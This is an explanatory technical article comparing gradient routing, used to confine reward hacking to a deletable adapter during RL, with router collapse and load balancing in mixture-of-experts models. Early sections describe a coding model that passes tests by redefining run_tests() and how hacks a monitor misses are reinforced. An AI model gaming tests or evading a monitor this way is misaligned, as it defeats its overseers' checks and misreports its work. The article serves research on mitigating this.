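# Keeping reward hacking in a separate module: what router collapse and load balancing in mixture-of-experts models teach gradient routing

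## What are gradient routing and expert routing, and why compare them?

Gradient routing trains a neural network so that chosen data change only a chosen part of it. If the method works, whatever the network learns from those data is stored in that part, which engineers can later delete. Expert routing is older and far more common. It divides a layer of a network into parallel sub-networks, called experts, and sends each piece of input through only a few of them. Models with such layers are called mixture-of-experts models.

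Both methods depend on a gate, a rule that decides which module a data point uses or updates. The gates in mixture-of-experts models have a well-documented tendency to send nearly everything to a few experts, and engineers have several remedies for it. Gradient routing faced a harder test when Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used it during reinforcement learning to confine a language model's cheating to a removable module. Whether the experience with mixture-of-experts models applies to gradient routing depends on how similar the two kinds of gate are.

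### Reinforcement learning and reward hacking

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model is called the policy and written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is its parameters. Given a prompt $q$, the policy assigns a probability to every possible output $o$. A trajectory is a prompt together with the output the policy produced for it. A reward function gives each trajectory a number, such as 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make trajectories with high reward more probable.

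A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ outputs, which receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of output $i$ is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of the output gets this same advantage. The full objective has two safeguards, a limit on how far one update can profit from moving the probabilities and a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Without them, the update follows the direction

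$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat{A}_i \, \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t}).$$

The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. Once the advantages are fixed, the update is a sum with one term per trajectory. Ward and colleagues point out that this makes routing possible, since each term can be applied to different parameters.

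Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built a coding task that allows this. The model receives most of its reward for passing unit tests, but its answer can redefine `run_tests()`, the function that runs them, and so pass without solving the problem. Suppose a group of four answers to a hard problem contains three honest failures with reward 0 and one hack with reward 1. Subtracting the mean (0.25) and dividing by the standard deviation (about 0.43) gives the hack an advantage of about +1.73 and each honest attempt about −0.58, so this one hack is enough to push the policy towards hacking and away from honest attempts.

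The obvious countermeasure is to use a monitor, a classifier that flags trajectories containing hacks, and to reduce the reward of whatever it flags. Hacks that the monitor misses keep their full reward, so they score higher than the penalised trajectories and become more common. Both Wong and colleagues and Ward and colleagues observed this in training.

### Gradient routing

Gradient routing leaves the reward alone and uses the monitor's verdict for something else, namely to choose which parameters learn from a trajectory. The method comes from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*. Ordinary training computes, for each data point, the gradient of the loss with respect to every parameter, and then lets all data points update all parameters. Gradient routing first multiplies each gradient by a mask that depends on the data point. With $L_i$ the loss on data point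 $i$, $\eta$ the learning rate and $m_i$ a mask with one entry per parameter, the simplest version is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_i m_i \odot \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. An entry of 1 lets the update through and an entry of 0 blocks it. The general definition of Cloud and colleagues is broader. It attaches a weight to each connection in the network's computation, and the weight can be any real number, though most of their applications use only zeros and ones.

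In code the mask usually acts on the output of a layer and relies on the stop-gradient operator, $\text{sg}(\cdot)$, which passes a value on unchanged but has a derivative of zero. A layer output $a$ becomes

$$a' = m \odot a + (1-m) \odot \text{sg}(a).$$

Whatever the mask, $a'$ has the same value as $a$, so the network's prediction does not change. Only the learning does.

Suppose a layer adds up the outputs of two modules, $R$ for wanted behaviour and $F$ for unwanted behaviour, so that $h = R(x) + F(x)$. On a data point that carries the label "unwanted", the training code computes

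$$h = \text{sg}(R(x)) + F(x)$$

instead. The sum is the same number as before, but $R$ receives no update. It still contributes to $h$, though, and the gradient that reaches $F$ therefore depends on what $R$ already does: $F$ learns whatever correction the pair still needs. After training, engineers delete $F$ and keep $h = R(x)$. Engineers call this deletion ablation. One awkward consequence is visible already, since the pair has trained together and nothing so far has trained $R$ to work alone.

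Cloud and colleagues first tried the idea on images of handwritten digits. Their network compressed each image to 32 numbers and reconstructed the image from them. They let the digits 0 to 4 update the encoding only through its first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 only through the other 16, and added a penalty on the size of the encoding to encourage the split. They then trained a separate decoder to reconstruct images from the second 16 numbers alone. It reconstructed 5 to 9 well but produced nearly the same picture for all images of 0 to 4. The failure on 0 to 4 is notable because a network trained on only one of these sets of digits can normally reconstruct the other too.

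For language models, Ward and colleagues replaced the two halves with a retain adapter and a forget adapter, which are two equal sets of new parameters added to a frozen model. Flagged trajectories update only the forget adapter, while all others update both.

### Mixture-of-experts layers

The modern sparse mixture-of-experts layer goes back to *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), whose experiments used up to thousands of experts but ran only a handful for each example. The aim was to increase capacity with little extra computation by letting a model hold many more parameters than it uses on any one token. Most leading open language models now have this design (Hernanz, 2026, *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*).

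Such a layer replaces the feed-forward network, the part of a language model's layer that processes each token separately, with $E$ experts $E_1, \dots, E_E$ and a router. The router is a learned matrix $W_r$. In the form that *RouterInterp* (2026) gives, it turns the internal representation $x$ of a token into one score per expert, and the scores into probabilities:

$$z = W_r x, \qquad g_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{E} e^{z_j}}.$$

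The layer then selects the set $\mathcal{T}$ of the $K$ experts with the highest probabilities, runs only those, and adds up their outputs with the probabilities as weights:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} g_i(x)\, E_i(x).$$

If four experts have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and $K = 2$, the layer outputs $0.5\,E_1(x) + 0.3\,E_2(x)$ and doesn't run the other two experts. Many recent models rescale the weights to sum to one, which would make them 0.625 and 0.375 here. The variant that Hernanz studies also adds a bias to each expert's score, which affects the layer's choice of experts but not their weights.

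The router makes this choice separately for every token at every layer, so two words in the same sentence can take different paths. Nobody assigns roles to the experts. ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts*, stress that there is no ready-made "code expert" or "reasoning expert", and that experts acquire any roles they have in training. Engineers do monitor each expert's load, which is its share of all selections in a batch. An equal share would be $1/E$. Without intervention, the loads tend to become very unequal, because a few experts receive more tokens, train more and so attract still more tokens.

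### Where the two kinds of gate differ

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method between the two extremes. It gives a language model separate modules for topics such as virology and cybersecurity, so that a developer can switch off the module for any one topic.

| | Who decides | What the decision governs | Share a module should get |
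|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts layer | a learned router, for each token | the forward path, and through it the update | about equal for all experts |
| Topic modules | labels on the data, for each batch | the forward path and the update | the topic's share of the data |
| Retain and forget adapters | a monitor, for each trajectory | the update only | the behaviour's share of the trajectories |

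The survey *Modular Deep Learning* (2023) distinguishes fixed routing, in which people allocate the modules by hand, from learned routing, in which training produces the function that allocates them. The topic modules clearly use fixed routing. The distinction isn't always sharp, since some expert routers also take in metadata or the output of a ready-made classifier, according to *Slicing and Dicing* (2026). Routing by a monitor is also hard to classify. No gradient flows into the monitor, so training can't change its rule the way it changes a router's. But the monitor labels text that the policy writes, and the policy can switch to a different hack that the monitor doesn't detect, whereas a virology paper keeps its label throughout training.

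The second difference is what the gate controls. In a mixture-of-experts layer, the choice of experts in the forward pass also determines which experts are updated. *Router Drift Control* (2026) shows that, for a single token, a selected expert gets an update proportional to its routing weight, while an unselected expert gets no direct update from that token. Gradient routing can separate the choice of which modules make a prediction from the choice of which modules are updated, and Cloud and colleagues regard this as a critical difference from methods that give each kind of data its own expert. Both modules then take part in every prediction, and the mask determines only which of them learns from it.

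Running both adapters on every trajectory matters most for hacks that the monitor misses. If the forget adapter ran only on flagged trajectories, an unflagged hack would have to come from the retain adapter, which would then learn to hack by itself. With both running, the forget adapter may already supply most of what the hack requires, leaving the retain adapter little to learn. Cloud and colleagues call this hypothesized effect absorption, and much of the case for using an imperfect monitor depends on it.

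Expert routing aims to give each expert an equal share of the data for efficiency. Large models spread their experts over many chips, and ElKady and colleagues note that one overloaded expert can delay a whole layer, while experts that rarely run waste memory. Equal load is not evidence that the experts do different things. *Routing in Gradient Space* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case of a router that picks experts uniformly at random, which balances the load perfectly but carries no information about the task.

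Giving a forget adapter an equal share of the data would be a mistake. Suppose 3% of trajectories contain hacks and a rule gives each of the two adapters exclusive use of half the data. Then at least 47% of all trajectories are honest work that updates only the adapter due for deletion. If hacking later rises to 60%, at least 10% of trajectories will teach the retain adapter to hack. The forget adapter's share should match the behaviour's share of the data, which may be tiny. In one experiment by Roland and colleagues, the text for all four topic modules together amounted to 1% of the general text.

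Roland and colleagues could count that text before training began, but this isn't possible in reinforcement learning, because the policy produces its own training data. *DeepSeekMath* calls this online sampling and notes that early outputs resemble those of the starting model, while later ones differ more and more. The model in Ward and colleagues' main experiment hacked in 4.7% of its answers before reinforcement learning, and came to hack in most of them when trained without any intervention. The gate is therefore part of a loop in which the adapters shape the trajectories, the monitor sorts them, and the sorting decides which adapter learns next. Expert routers are part of a similar loop, in which an expert's use determines its training, which in turn determines its use.

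The separation produced by gradient routing can also fade during training. Cloud and colleagues trained a small agent with two experts to reach two kinds of square on a five-by-five grid, and routed the updates from labelled episodes to the matching expert. A learned gate mixed the experts' outputs. When they replaced this gate with a constant half-and-half mix and kept the gradient routing, the experts began to specialise but, on average, lost their specialisation as training went on. This setting is much simpler than a language model, but the result makes it unsafe to assume that an early separation will last until the end of training when the policy generates its own training data throughout.

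## Why do learned routers collapse?

The usual explanation for router collapse is a feedback loop in which busy experts train more and so attract still more tokens. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* described this loop in 2017 and credited Eigen and colleagues with observing it in 2013. Research from 2026 reports two problems that the loop doesn't explain. Some routers are badly unbalanced before training starts, and some experts contribute almost nothing even though they receive an equal share of the tokens.

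### The feedback loop

Suppose a layer has two experts, A and B, and sends each token to one of them. Let $d$ be A's lead, the average amount by which A's score exceeds B's. Tokens differ, so some still go to B, and a simple assumption for A's share of the tokens is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

Suppose also that each batch raises an expert's score by twice its share of the tokens, because an expert that trains more becomes more useful. A then gains $2p$ and B gains $2(1-p)$, so the lead grows according to

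$$d_{t+1} = d_t + 2(2p_t - 1).$$

By chance, A starts with 55% of the tokens, a lead of 0.20 in score. In the first batch, A's score rises by 1.10 and B's by 0.90, so the lead doubles to 0.40. With 1,000 tokens per batch, the next steps are as follows.

| Batch | A's lead | Tokens to A | Tokens to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 550 | 450 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 599 | 401 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 689 | 311 |
| 4 | 1.55 | 825 | 175 |
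| 5 | 2.85 | 946 | 54 |
| 6 | 4.64 | 990 | 10 |

B was no worse an expert than A at the start, and it would have won if it had begun with 55% of the tokens. Slower learning only delays the result. If each batch raises the scores by $c$ times the share instead of twice the share, a small lead grows by a factor of about $1 + c/2$ per batch. That factor is above 1 for any positive $c$, so only an exact tie would last.

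The loop does damage when one expert improves on every kind of token at once, as in the example, which treats all tokens as alike. If A improved only on code and B only on prose, the same loop would lead them to usefully specialise. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* describes a "virtuous cycle" in which the router's weights diversify as the experts specialise.

Why should training on a token raise an expert's score for similar tokens? Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, derived the answer from the gradients. Let $r_i$ be the row of the router matrix that scores expert $i$, and let $w_{i,k}$ be a row of the weights through which the expert reads its input. For a token $x$ that goes to this expert,

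$$\nabla_{r_i} L = \gamma_i\, x, \qquad \nabla_{w_{i,k}} L = \delta_{i,k}\, x,$$

where $\gamma_i$ and $\delta_{i,k}$ are plain numbers. Both the router row and the expert therefore move along the direction of the same token. If giving the expert more weight would have lowered the loss, the update adds some of $x$ to $r_i$, and similar tokens will score higher for that expert next time. If more weight would have raised the loss, the update subtracts some of $x$. In layers that compute the weights from the selected experts alone, the router row of an unselected expert gets no update from the token, just like the expert itself. Expert B thus learns nothing from the tokens that go to A, even if it could have handled them better.

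Ahrac and colleagues also looked for traces of this shared history in trained models. In OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, tokens with higher router scores produced stronger responses inside the expert. In OLMoE, they also removed the part of each expert's input that lies along its router row, while keeping the choice of experts fixed. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the loss by 1.6 to 54 times the median increase from removing 32 control directions. So the expert uses information that lies along its router row. This is good evidence that routers and experts learn together, though it doesn't show how often a chance lead determines which experts the router ends up favoring.

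### MaxVio

The standard measure of imbalance is MaxVio, which *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced. With $L_i$ the number of tokens that go to expert $i$ and $\bar{L}$ the mean over all experts,

$$\text{MaxVio} = \frac{\max_i L_i - \bar{L}}{\bar{L}}.$$

MaxVio is 0 when the load is perfectly balanced. In the two-expert example, it is 0.10 in the first batch, since 550 is 10% more than 500, and 0.98 in the sixth. *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (2026) gives its maximum as $E/K - 1$, reached when every token goes to the same $K$ of $E$ experts. In one of the paper's tests, with 64 experts and no balancing, MaxVio was 6.10 after a change in the training data, so the busiest expert received about seven times an equal share of the tokens.

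MaxVio depends only on the busiest expert. Suppose one of 64 experts receives no tokens and the other 63 share them equally. Each of the 63 then has 64/63 of the mean load, and MaxVio is 0.016. This is lower than the values of 0.028 to 0.044 that *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* reports for variants of its balancing method, so one dead expert could easily go unnoticed. *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* also counts the experts in each layer whose share falls below a threshold, which detects such cases.

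### Routers that start out unbalanced

Routing can be unbalanced before the feedback loop begins. *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick) studies routers at random initialisation, before any expert has gained from extra training, and traces the imbalance to the hidden states, the internal representations of tokens that enter the router. If the hidden states of different tokens are too alike, even a random router sends them to the same experts.

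To see why, write the hidden state of token $n$ as $x_n = \mu + \xi_n$, where $\mu$ is the average over all tokens and $\xi_n$ is what distinguishes this one. The score of expert $i$ is then

$$r_i \cdot x_n = r_i \cdot \mu + r_i \cdot \xi_n.$$

The first term is the same for every token. Suppose it puts expert A's score 0.4 above expert B's. If the second term changes this gap by an amount distributed uniformly between −1 and +1, A receives 70% of the tokens. If the tokens are more alike and the change lies between −0.2 and +0.2, A receives all of them, even before any expert has trained.

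In a companion paper, *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026), the same three researchers proved a bound on how far two tokens' scores can differ when their hidden states are close, and checked it in five trained models. Similar hidden states always got similar scores, while different hidden states could get similar or different ones. They also found that tokens in a text become more alike from layer to layer in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Deep networks are therefore at particular risk. One remedy Wang and colleagues propose is to shrink each layer's contribution by a factor of $1/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the number of layers. Routing itself may also make the problem worse. *On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts* (Chi, Dong and colleagues, 2022) argued that learning to route pulls tokens into clusters around the experts.

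Hernanz has the best evidence that a shared direction in the hidden states can matter more than unequal training. The experiments compared two optimisers, which are rules for turning gradients into parameter updates. Under the common optimiser AdamW, experts with more tokens also received larger updates (correlation 0.38). Muon, a newer optimiser, gives each expert's weights an update of about the same size regardless of token count, and the correlation fell to 0.02. The first mixture-of-experts layer was harder to balance under Muon, although Hernanz had expected the more equal updates to weaken the feedback loop and make balancing easier. Soon after training began, that layer's busiest expert had about four times its equal share of tokens under Muon and 1.14 times under AdamW, even though a slowly adjusting bias was correcting the loads in both cases.

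With Muon, the hidden states entering this layer had an average cosine similarity of about 0.4, compared with 0.07 with AdamW. A value of 1 would mean they all point in the same direction. Hernanz subtracted the average hidden state from the router's input but left the experts' input unchanged. The busiest expert's load fell from 3.3–4.7 times its share to 1.11–1.16 times, and the loss barely changed. So the shared direction caused the overload in these runs.

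Similar hidden states can't be the whole explanation, though. When Hernanz used Muon for the routed experts alone, the hidden states were much less alike, but the first layer was even harder to balance by one measure, the distance between the largest and smallest bias. The feedback loop may also operate in the router. Each router row learns only from the tokens its expert receives, and Hernanz suspects that unequal loads make the rows diverge, though the experiments didn't test this. The models were also small, using at most 108 million parameters per token.

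Imbalance in the first layers also occurs in much larger models, and it can get worse late in training. Hernanz cites the technical report on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model trained with two balancing methods at once. The busiest expert in its first mixture-of-experts layer received 4.8 times an equal share of tokens early on and about 12 times after 12 trillion training tokens, while the busiest expert in a typical layer stayed near 1.2 times. In preliminary runs of another model, Laguna M.1, the experts began to collapse only after about 450 billion tokens, one layer after another.

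### Experts that fail under a balanced load

Equal loads would rule out the failures described so far, but the experts could still be useless. Li, Jin and colleagues trained models of about 50 billion parameters, with 512 experts per layer and eight active for each token, and distinguished two ways the experts failed. In over-specialisation, a few experts receive most of the tokens, as in the feedback loop. In under-specialisation, every expert gets its fair share of tokens, but the experts respond to similar tokens and many contribute little.

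One sign of under-specialisation was a small gap between the highest score and the eighth-highest, which means that the eight selected experts are almost interchangeable with those that just missed selection. With AdamW, early layers were more prone to under-specialisation and later layers to over-specialisation. But Nemotron 3 Ultra, which also trained with AdamW, had its worst overload in the first mixture-of-experts layer, so a layer's depth alone doesn't determine how it will fail.

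Li and colleagues also applied the MaxVio formula to the total weight each expert's output receives, instead of the number of tokens. The two versions can differ greatly. Suppose a layer has four experts and selects two per token. Half of the tokens go to A and C and the other half to B and D. A and B always get a weight of 0.95, while C and D get 0.05. All four experts receive equally many tokens, so the ordinary MaxVio is 0. But A and B each receive 47.5% of the total weight, against a mean of 25%, so the weight-based MaxVio is 0.9. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* had already separated the two quantities in 2017, but it addressed the reverse case, in which experts with equal total weight receive unequal numbers of tokens and the hardware is overloaded.

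#### The z-loss

A common training term called the router z-loss can contribute to collapse. *ST-MoE* (2022) introduced it to keep training stable, because very large scores can cause numerical errors. For a token with scores $z_1, \dots, z_E$ the penalty is

$$\Big(\log \sum_{j=1}^{E} e^{z_j}\Big)^2,$$

averaged over the batch. According to Li and colleagues, many engineers wrongly regard it as a tool for balancing the load. The formula treats each token separately and so can't register whether different tokens go to different experts. With two experts, a pair of tokens with scores (1, 0) and (0, 1) uses both, while a pair with scores (1, 0) and (1, 0) uses only the first, yet the average penalty is about 1.72 in both cases. If every token has scores of 0 and −10, one expert gets everything and the penalty is close to zero.

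Li and colleagues found that a large coefficient on the z-loss caused a catastrophic collapse of the experts in the last layer, although it helped the first layers. At the usual coefficient of 0.001, however, *OLMoE* (2024) reports that the z-loss reduced spikes in the loss and improved performance, while slowing training by about 2%.

#### Experts that shrink

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), largely the same group, found a different failure in even sparser models. They trained models of 60 and 180 billion parameters with 768 experts per layer, eight of which process any given token, plus a shared expert that processes every token. In the lower layers, the weights of the routed experts grew at first and then shrank, in some cases to less than a tenth of their initial size. The training loss kept falling, and the loads eventually looked healthy. But masking every routed expert in an affected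 layer hardly changed the model's quality, because nearly all of the layer's useful output came from the shared expert.

The shrinking comes partly from a detail of AdamW. At each step the optimiser changes a weight $w$ by

$$-\eta\left(\frac{\hat{m}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}}+\epsilon} + \lambda w\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat{m}$ and $\hat{v}$ are running averages of the gradient and its square, and $\lambda$ sets how fast weights decay towards zero. The small constant $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, is there to prevent division by zero. For a steady gradient of $10^{-10}$, however, $\epsilon$ dominates the denominator and cuts the learning step to about 1% of its normal size, while the decay continues at its full rate. With $\epsilon = 10^{-12}$ the step would keep 99% of its size.

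Jin and colleagues found that a smaller $\epsilon$ stopped the weights from collapsing, as did switching to Muon. Performance on downstream tasks did not improve accordingly, so healthy-sized weights did not guarantee useful experts either. The tiny gradients were probably a symptom. Jin and colleagues propose that each layer's role is largely settled in the first few thousand steps. If the later layers learn to work without a lower layer's experts in this period, those experts receive almost no gradient and can hardly recover. This is again a feedback loop, but it runs between layers, so balancing the load among experts within a layer doesn't interrupt it.

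Based on this explanation, Jin and colleagues briefly add a second language-modelling loss at the start of training, which trains the output of the first mixture-of-experts layer to predict the next token directly. Later layers can't reduce this loss, so the first layer's experts have to learn something useful, which the later layers can come to rely on. In the 180-billion-parameter model, they used the extra loss for 4,000 of 135,000 steps, about 3% of training. It prevented the collapse, improved the load balance and raised scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning, by 2.8 and 4.8 points. These effects lasted after the loss was removed, which supports the idea of an early critical period.

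In gradient routing, the direct counterpart of the masking test is ablation, which removes the forget adapter. The number of trajectories that update the adapter doesn't measure how much of the hacking behavior the adapter contains, just as an expert's load doesn't measure how much the expert contributes.

### Starved, negligible and redundant experts

Experts can also duplicate one another even when their outputs are strong and their loads are equal. In the extreme case, two experts are exact copies and each gets half of the tokens. MaxVio is then 0, but engineers could delete one expert and send its tokens to the other without changing any output. The router's gradient is also zero if the weights of the selected experts sum to one, because the output is the same whichever copy the router picks.

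Engineers sometimes start with identical experts on purpose. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Routing in Visual Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes converting an ordinary video model into a mixture-of-experts model whose routed experts all begin as exact copies of one network, and documents several training failures. Experts that start with different weights can also become redundant. Omi, Sen and Farhadi (2025) argue in *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* that pressure to balance loads can make a router send similar tokens to different experts at different times, so several experts have to learn the same things.

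Failing experts therefore fall into three groups, which masking can tell apart better than load figures can.

| | Load | Effect of masking |
|---|---|---|
| Starved experts | close to zero, while a few others are overloaded | small for the starved experts, large for the busy ones |
| Experts with negligible output | can be equal | small even if all routed experts in the layer are masked |
| Redundant experts | can be equal | small if a similar expert takes over the tokens, large if all are masked |

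The groups can overlap. The under-specialised experts that Li and colleagues describe are often both redundant and weak, because the shared expert dominates the layer's output.

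## Do balancing losses protect specialisation or erase it?

A balancing loss is an extra training term that penalises unequal load across experts. It can protect specialisation by keeping every expert in training, since an untrained expert can't specialise, but it can also erase specialisation by pushing the router to spread similar tokens over every expert. Which effect is stronger seems to depend mostly on the range of text over which the loss measures load. However, nearly all the evidence comes from models where equal load was a reasonable aim, and it isn't a reasonable aim for every kind of data.

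### The standard loss

Let $f_i$ be expert $i$'s share of all selections in a batch, and let $P_i$ be the average probability $g_i(x)$ that the router gives this expert, taken over all tokens, including those that go elsewhere. The standard loss, in the form that Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, give, is

$$L_{\text{bal}} = E \sum_{i=1}^{E} f_i P_i.$$

Training adds it to the language-modelling loss with a small coefficient, often between 0.001 and 0.01.

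Only $P_i$ carries a gradient. The share $f_i$ comes from counting selections, and a tiny change in a token's scores normally leaves its selected experts the same, so the derivative of $f_i$ is zero. In the gradient, $f_i$ is just a constant that acts like a price on the expert's probability. For one token $x$ in a batch of $T$ tokens,

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{bal}}}{\partial z_j} = \frac{E}{T}\, g_j(x)\Big(f_j - \sum_{i=1}^{E} f_i\, g_i(x)\Big).$$

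The bracket compares expert $j$'s load with an average load weighted by the token's probabilities. Training lowers the scores of experts above this average and raises the scores of those below it. Suppose four experts have loads of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The table shows the direction and relative size of the changes to their scores for two tokens, leaving out the factor $1/T$.

| | A (40%) | B (30%) | C (20%) | D (10%) |
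|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided token: probabilities | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Push on its scores | −0.15 | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.15 |
| Token that prefers A: probabilities | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Push on its scores | −0.17 | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.10 |

The second token may well belong with A, but the balancing loss pushes it away from A slightly harder than it pushes the undecided token. The balancing loss doesn't depend on how well an expert handles the token, and only the language-modelling loss can counteract it.

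### Why the minimum is equal use

The formula is easiest to analyse if the average probabilities match the loads, so that $P_i = f_i$. Write each load as the equal share plus a deviation, $f_i = 1/E + \delta_i$. The deviations sum to zero, so

$$L_{\text{bal}} = E\sum_{i=1}^{E} \Big(\frac{1}{E} + \delta_i\Big)^2 = 1 + E \sum_{i=1}^{E} \delta_i^2.$$

The loss is therefore 1 when all experts have equal loads, and it rises to a maximum of $E$ when one expert gets the whole load. The second term is the squared coefficient of variation of the load (its variance divided by its squared mean). *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* used this term as a loss in 2017, with a smooth estimate in place of the counts.

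In practice $P_i$ and $f_i$ can differ. *Relax Within, Balance Across* (2026) gives the general expansion, which replaces the squared deviation with the product of the two deviations, and that product can be negative. For example, loads of 60% and 40% with average probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 give a loss of 0.96, which is below the supposed minimum. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the standard loss as a heuristic. It replaces that loss with a function of the router's average probabilities over the whole training distribution, estimated with a running average.

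Their function must be strictly convex and treat all experts alike, so its only minimum is at equal use. Relabelling the experts leaves the function's value unchanged, and averaging over all relabellings gives equal use. Strict convexity then makes the value at equal use lower than anywhere else. A different function of this kind may train better, but its target will still be equal use.

Experts can specialise even when they are used equally. If half the tokens are code and half are prose, a confident router that sends all code to expert A and all prose to expert B has a balancing loss of 1, the same as a router that picks at random. But if 90% of tokens are code, this router has a loss of $2(0.81 + 0.01) = 1.64$, and sending some of the code to B would lower it.

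A balanced division can also depend on the current mix of data. Suppose 40% of tokens come from images and the rest from text, and expert A gets 80% of the image tokens and 30% of the text tokens. Its total load is 50%. If images later make up 80% of the tokens, its load rises to 70%, although the router hasn't changed. *Relax Within, Balance Across* addresses this by balancing image and text tokens separately, which keeps loads stable but gives up the division of experts between images and text.

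### Balance within a micro-batch or across the whole batch

In large-scale training, each chip processes a micro-batch, which may contain only a few sequences. The global batch is all the text that contributes to one update. Qiu and colleagues point out that most open training frameworks compute the balancing loss within each micro-batch and then average the results. If a micro-batch contains only code and the router sends it all to A, the loss for that micro-batch is 2, even if the rest of the global batch contains enough prose for B to receive as much text as A. The router can reduce that loss only by spreading code over both experts.

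Qiu and colleagues fix this by adding up the selection counts from all chips before computing $f_i$. Each chip has to share only one number per expert. They tested this on models with 3.4, 15 and 43 billion parameters. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, fell in all three.

| Model and training data | Sequences in the balance | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion parameters, 120 billion tokens | 4 | 8.167 | 41.63 |
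| | 512 | 8.038 | 43.48 |
| 15 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens | 16 | 5.778 | 59.99 |
| | 512 | 5.603 | 60.78 |
| 43 billion parameters, 120 billion tokens | 8 | 5.862 | 54.98 |
| | 128 | 5.779 | 57.30 |

Scores on individual benchmarks were less regular. In a longer run of the smallest model, the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 21.30 with 4 sequences to 28.81 with 128, then fell to 25.40 with 512.

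A larger group of tokens also gives a less noisy estimate of the load, which could explain the gain without any change in specialisation. To check this, Qiu and colleagues computed the load from as many tokens as a micro-batch holds, but drew them at random from the global batch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the full global batch, so the gain came mostly from the variety of the text rather than the number of tokens. Cutting the coefficient of the micro-batch loss to half or an eighth of its usual value didn't help much, and perplexity stayed above 8.15.

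The experts also divided the data differently. With micro-batch balance, no expert received more than 15% of selections on code or mathematics, and usage was similar across domains. With global balance, many experts had frequencies above 20% on mathematics, and related domains, such as Chinese law and Chinese literature, shared many of their busiest experts. These selection frequencies don't prove that the experts learned different skills.

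Timing also mattered. In runs of 100,000 steps, the smallest model reached a perplexity of 7.199 with global balance throughout and 7.383 with micro-batch balance throughout. Switching from micro-batch to global balance after 10,000 steps gave 7.283, and switching after 50,000 gave 7.322. Switching from global to micro-batch balance halfway through gave 7.373, losing nearly all of the advantage. So the early balancing rule has lasting effects, but starting with global balance doesn't preserve the division between experts if a stricter rule is applied later.

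Global balancing slows training because individual chips can still have uneven loads. For the largest model, each training step took 5.8% longer. Adding a very weak micro-batch balancing loss reduced the slowdown to 2.6% with little drop in quality.

### A test with a known division

Ordinary training text has no correct assignment of tokens to experts, so it is hard to tell how well a router has divided it. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) built a data set with a plausible correct assignment, using equal amounts of Wikipedia text in eight languages with different scripts. Their small model has one mixture-of-experts layer with 32 experts and selects four per token, so each language can have four experts to itself.

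Falke and colleagues compared the learned routers with a reference router that sends each language to its own four experts. Applying this rule to every token gave a higher loss than learned routing, because digits, punctuation and many names occur in all the languages. They therefore trained a classifier to guess the language from the token, applied the rule only to the half of the tokens that it classified most confidently, and let the router place the rest. This gave a lower loss than every learned router they tested.

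Each result includes two measures. Routing purity is the share of an expert's language-specific tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over experts. Expert utilisation is $\sum_i \min(f_i, 1/E)$, which is 1 when all experts have equal load.

Falke and colleagues trained 98 configurations, varying the coefficient, the number of sequences over which load was balanced (from 1 to 64) and the balancing method. The four methods were the standard loss, an adjustable expert bias, Sinkhorn routing (an approximate balancing procedure) and an algorithm that gives every expert exactly the same number of tokens. When the loss balanced each sequence separately, purity fell almost linearly as utilisation rose. Balancing over more sequences allowed more of both. With enough sequences, all four methods worked well, with only minor differences between them.

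The effect of scope also appeared in models with 9.6 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text. Runs that balanced over 4, 16 and 64 sequences all had a utilisation of about 0.96, but those with a larger scope had a clearly lower loss, especially on specialised text such as mathematics.

A hard limit on the number of tokens per expert removed the benefit. Some systems skip tokens above such a limit, and purity fell as the limit became stricter. With this limit, strong balancing over few sequences gave the lowest loss. It avoided skipped tokens but reduced specialisation.

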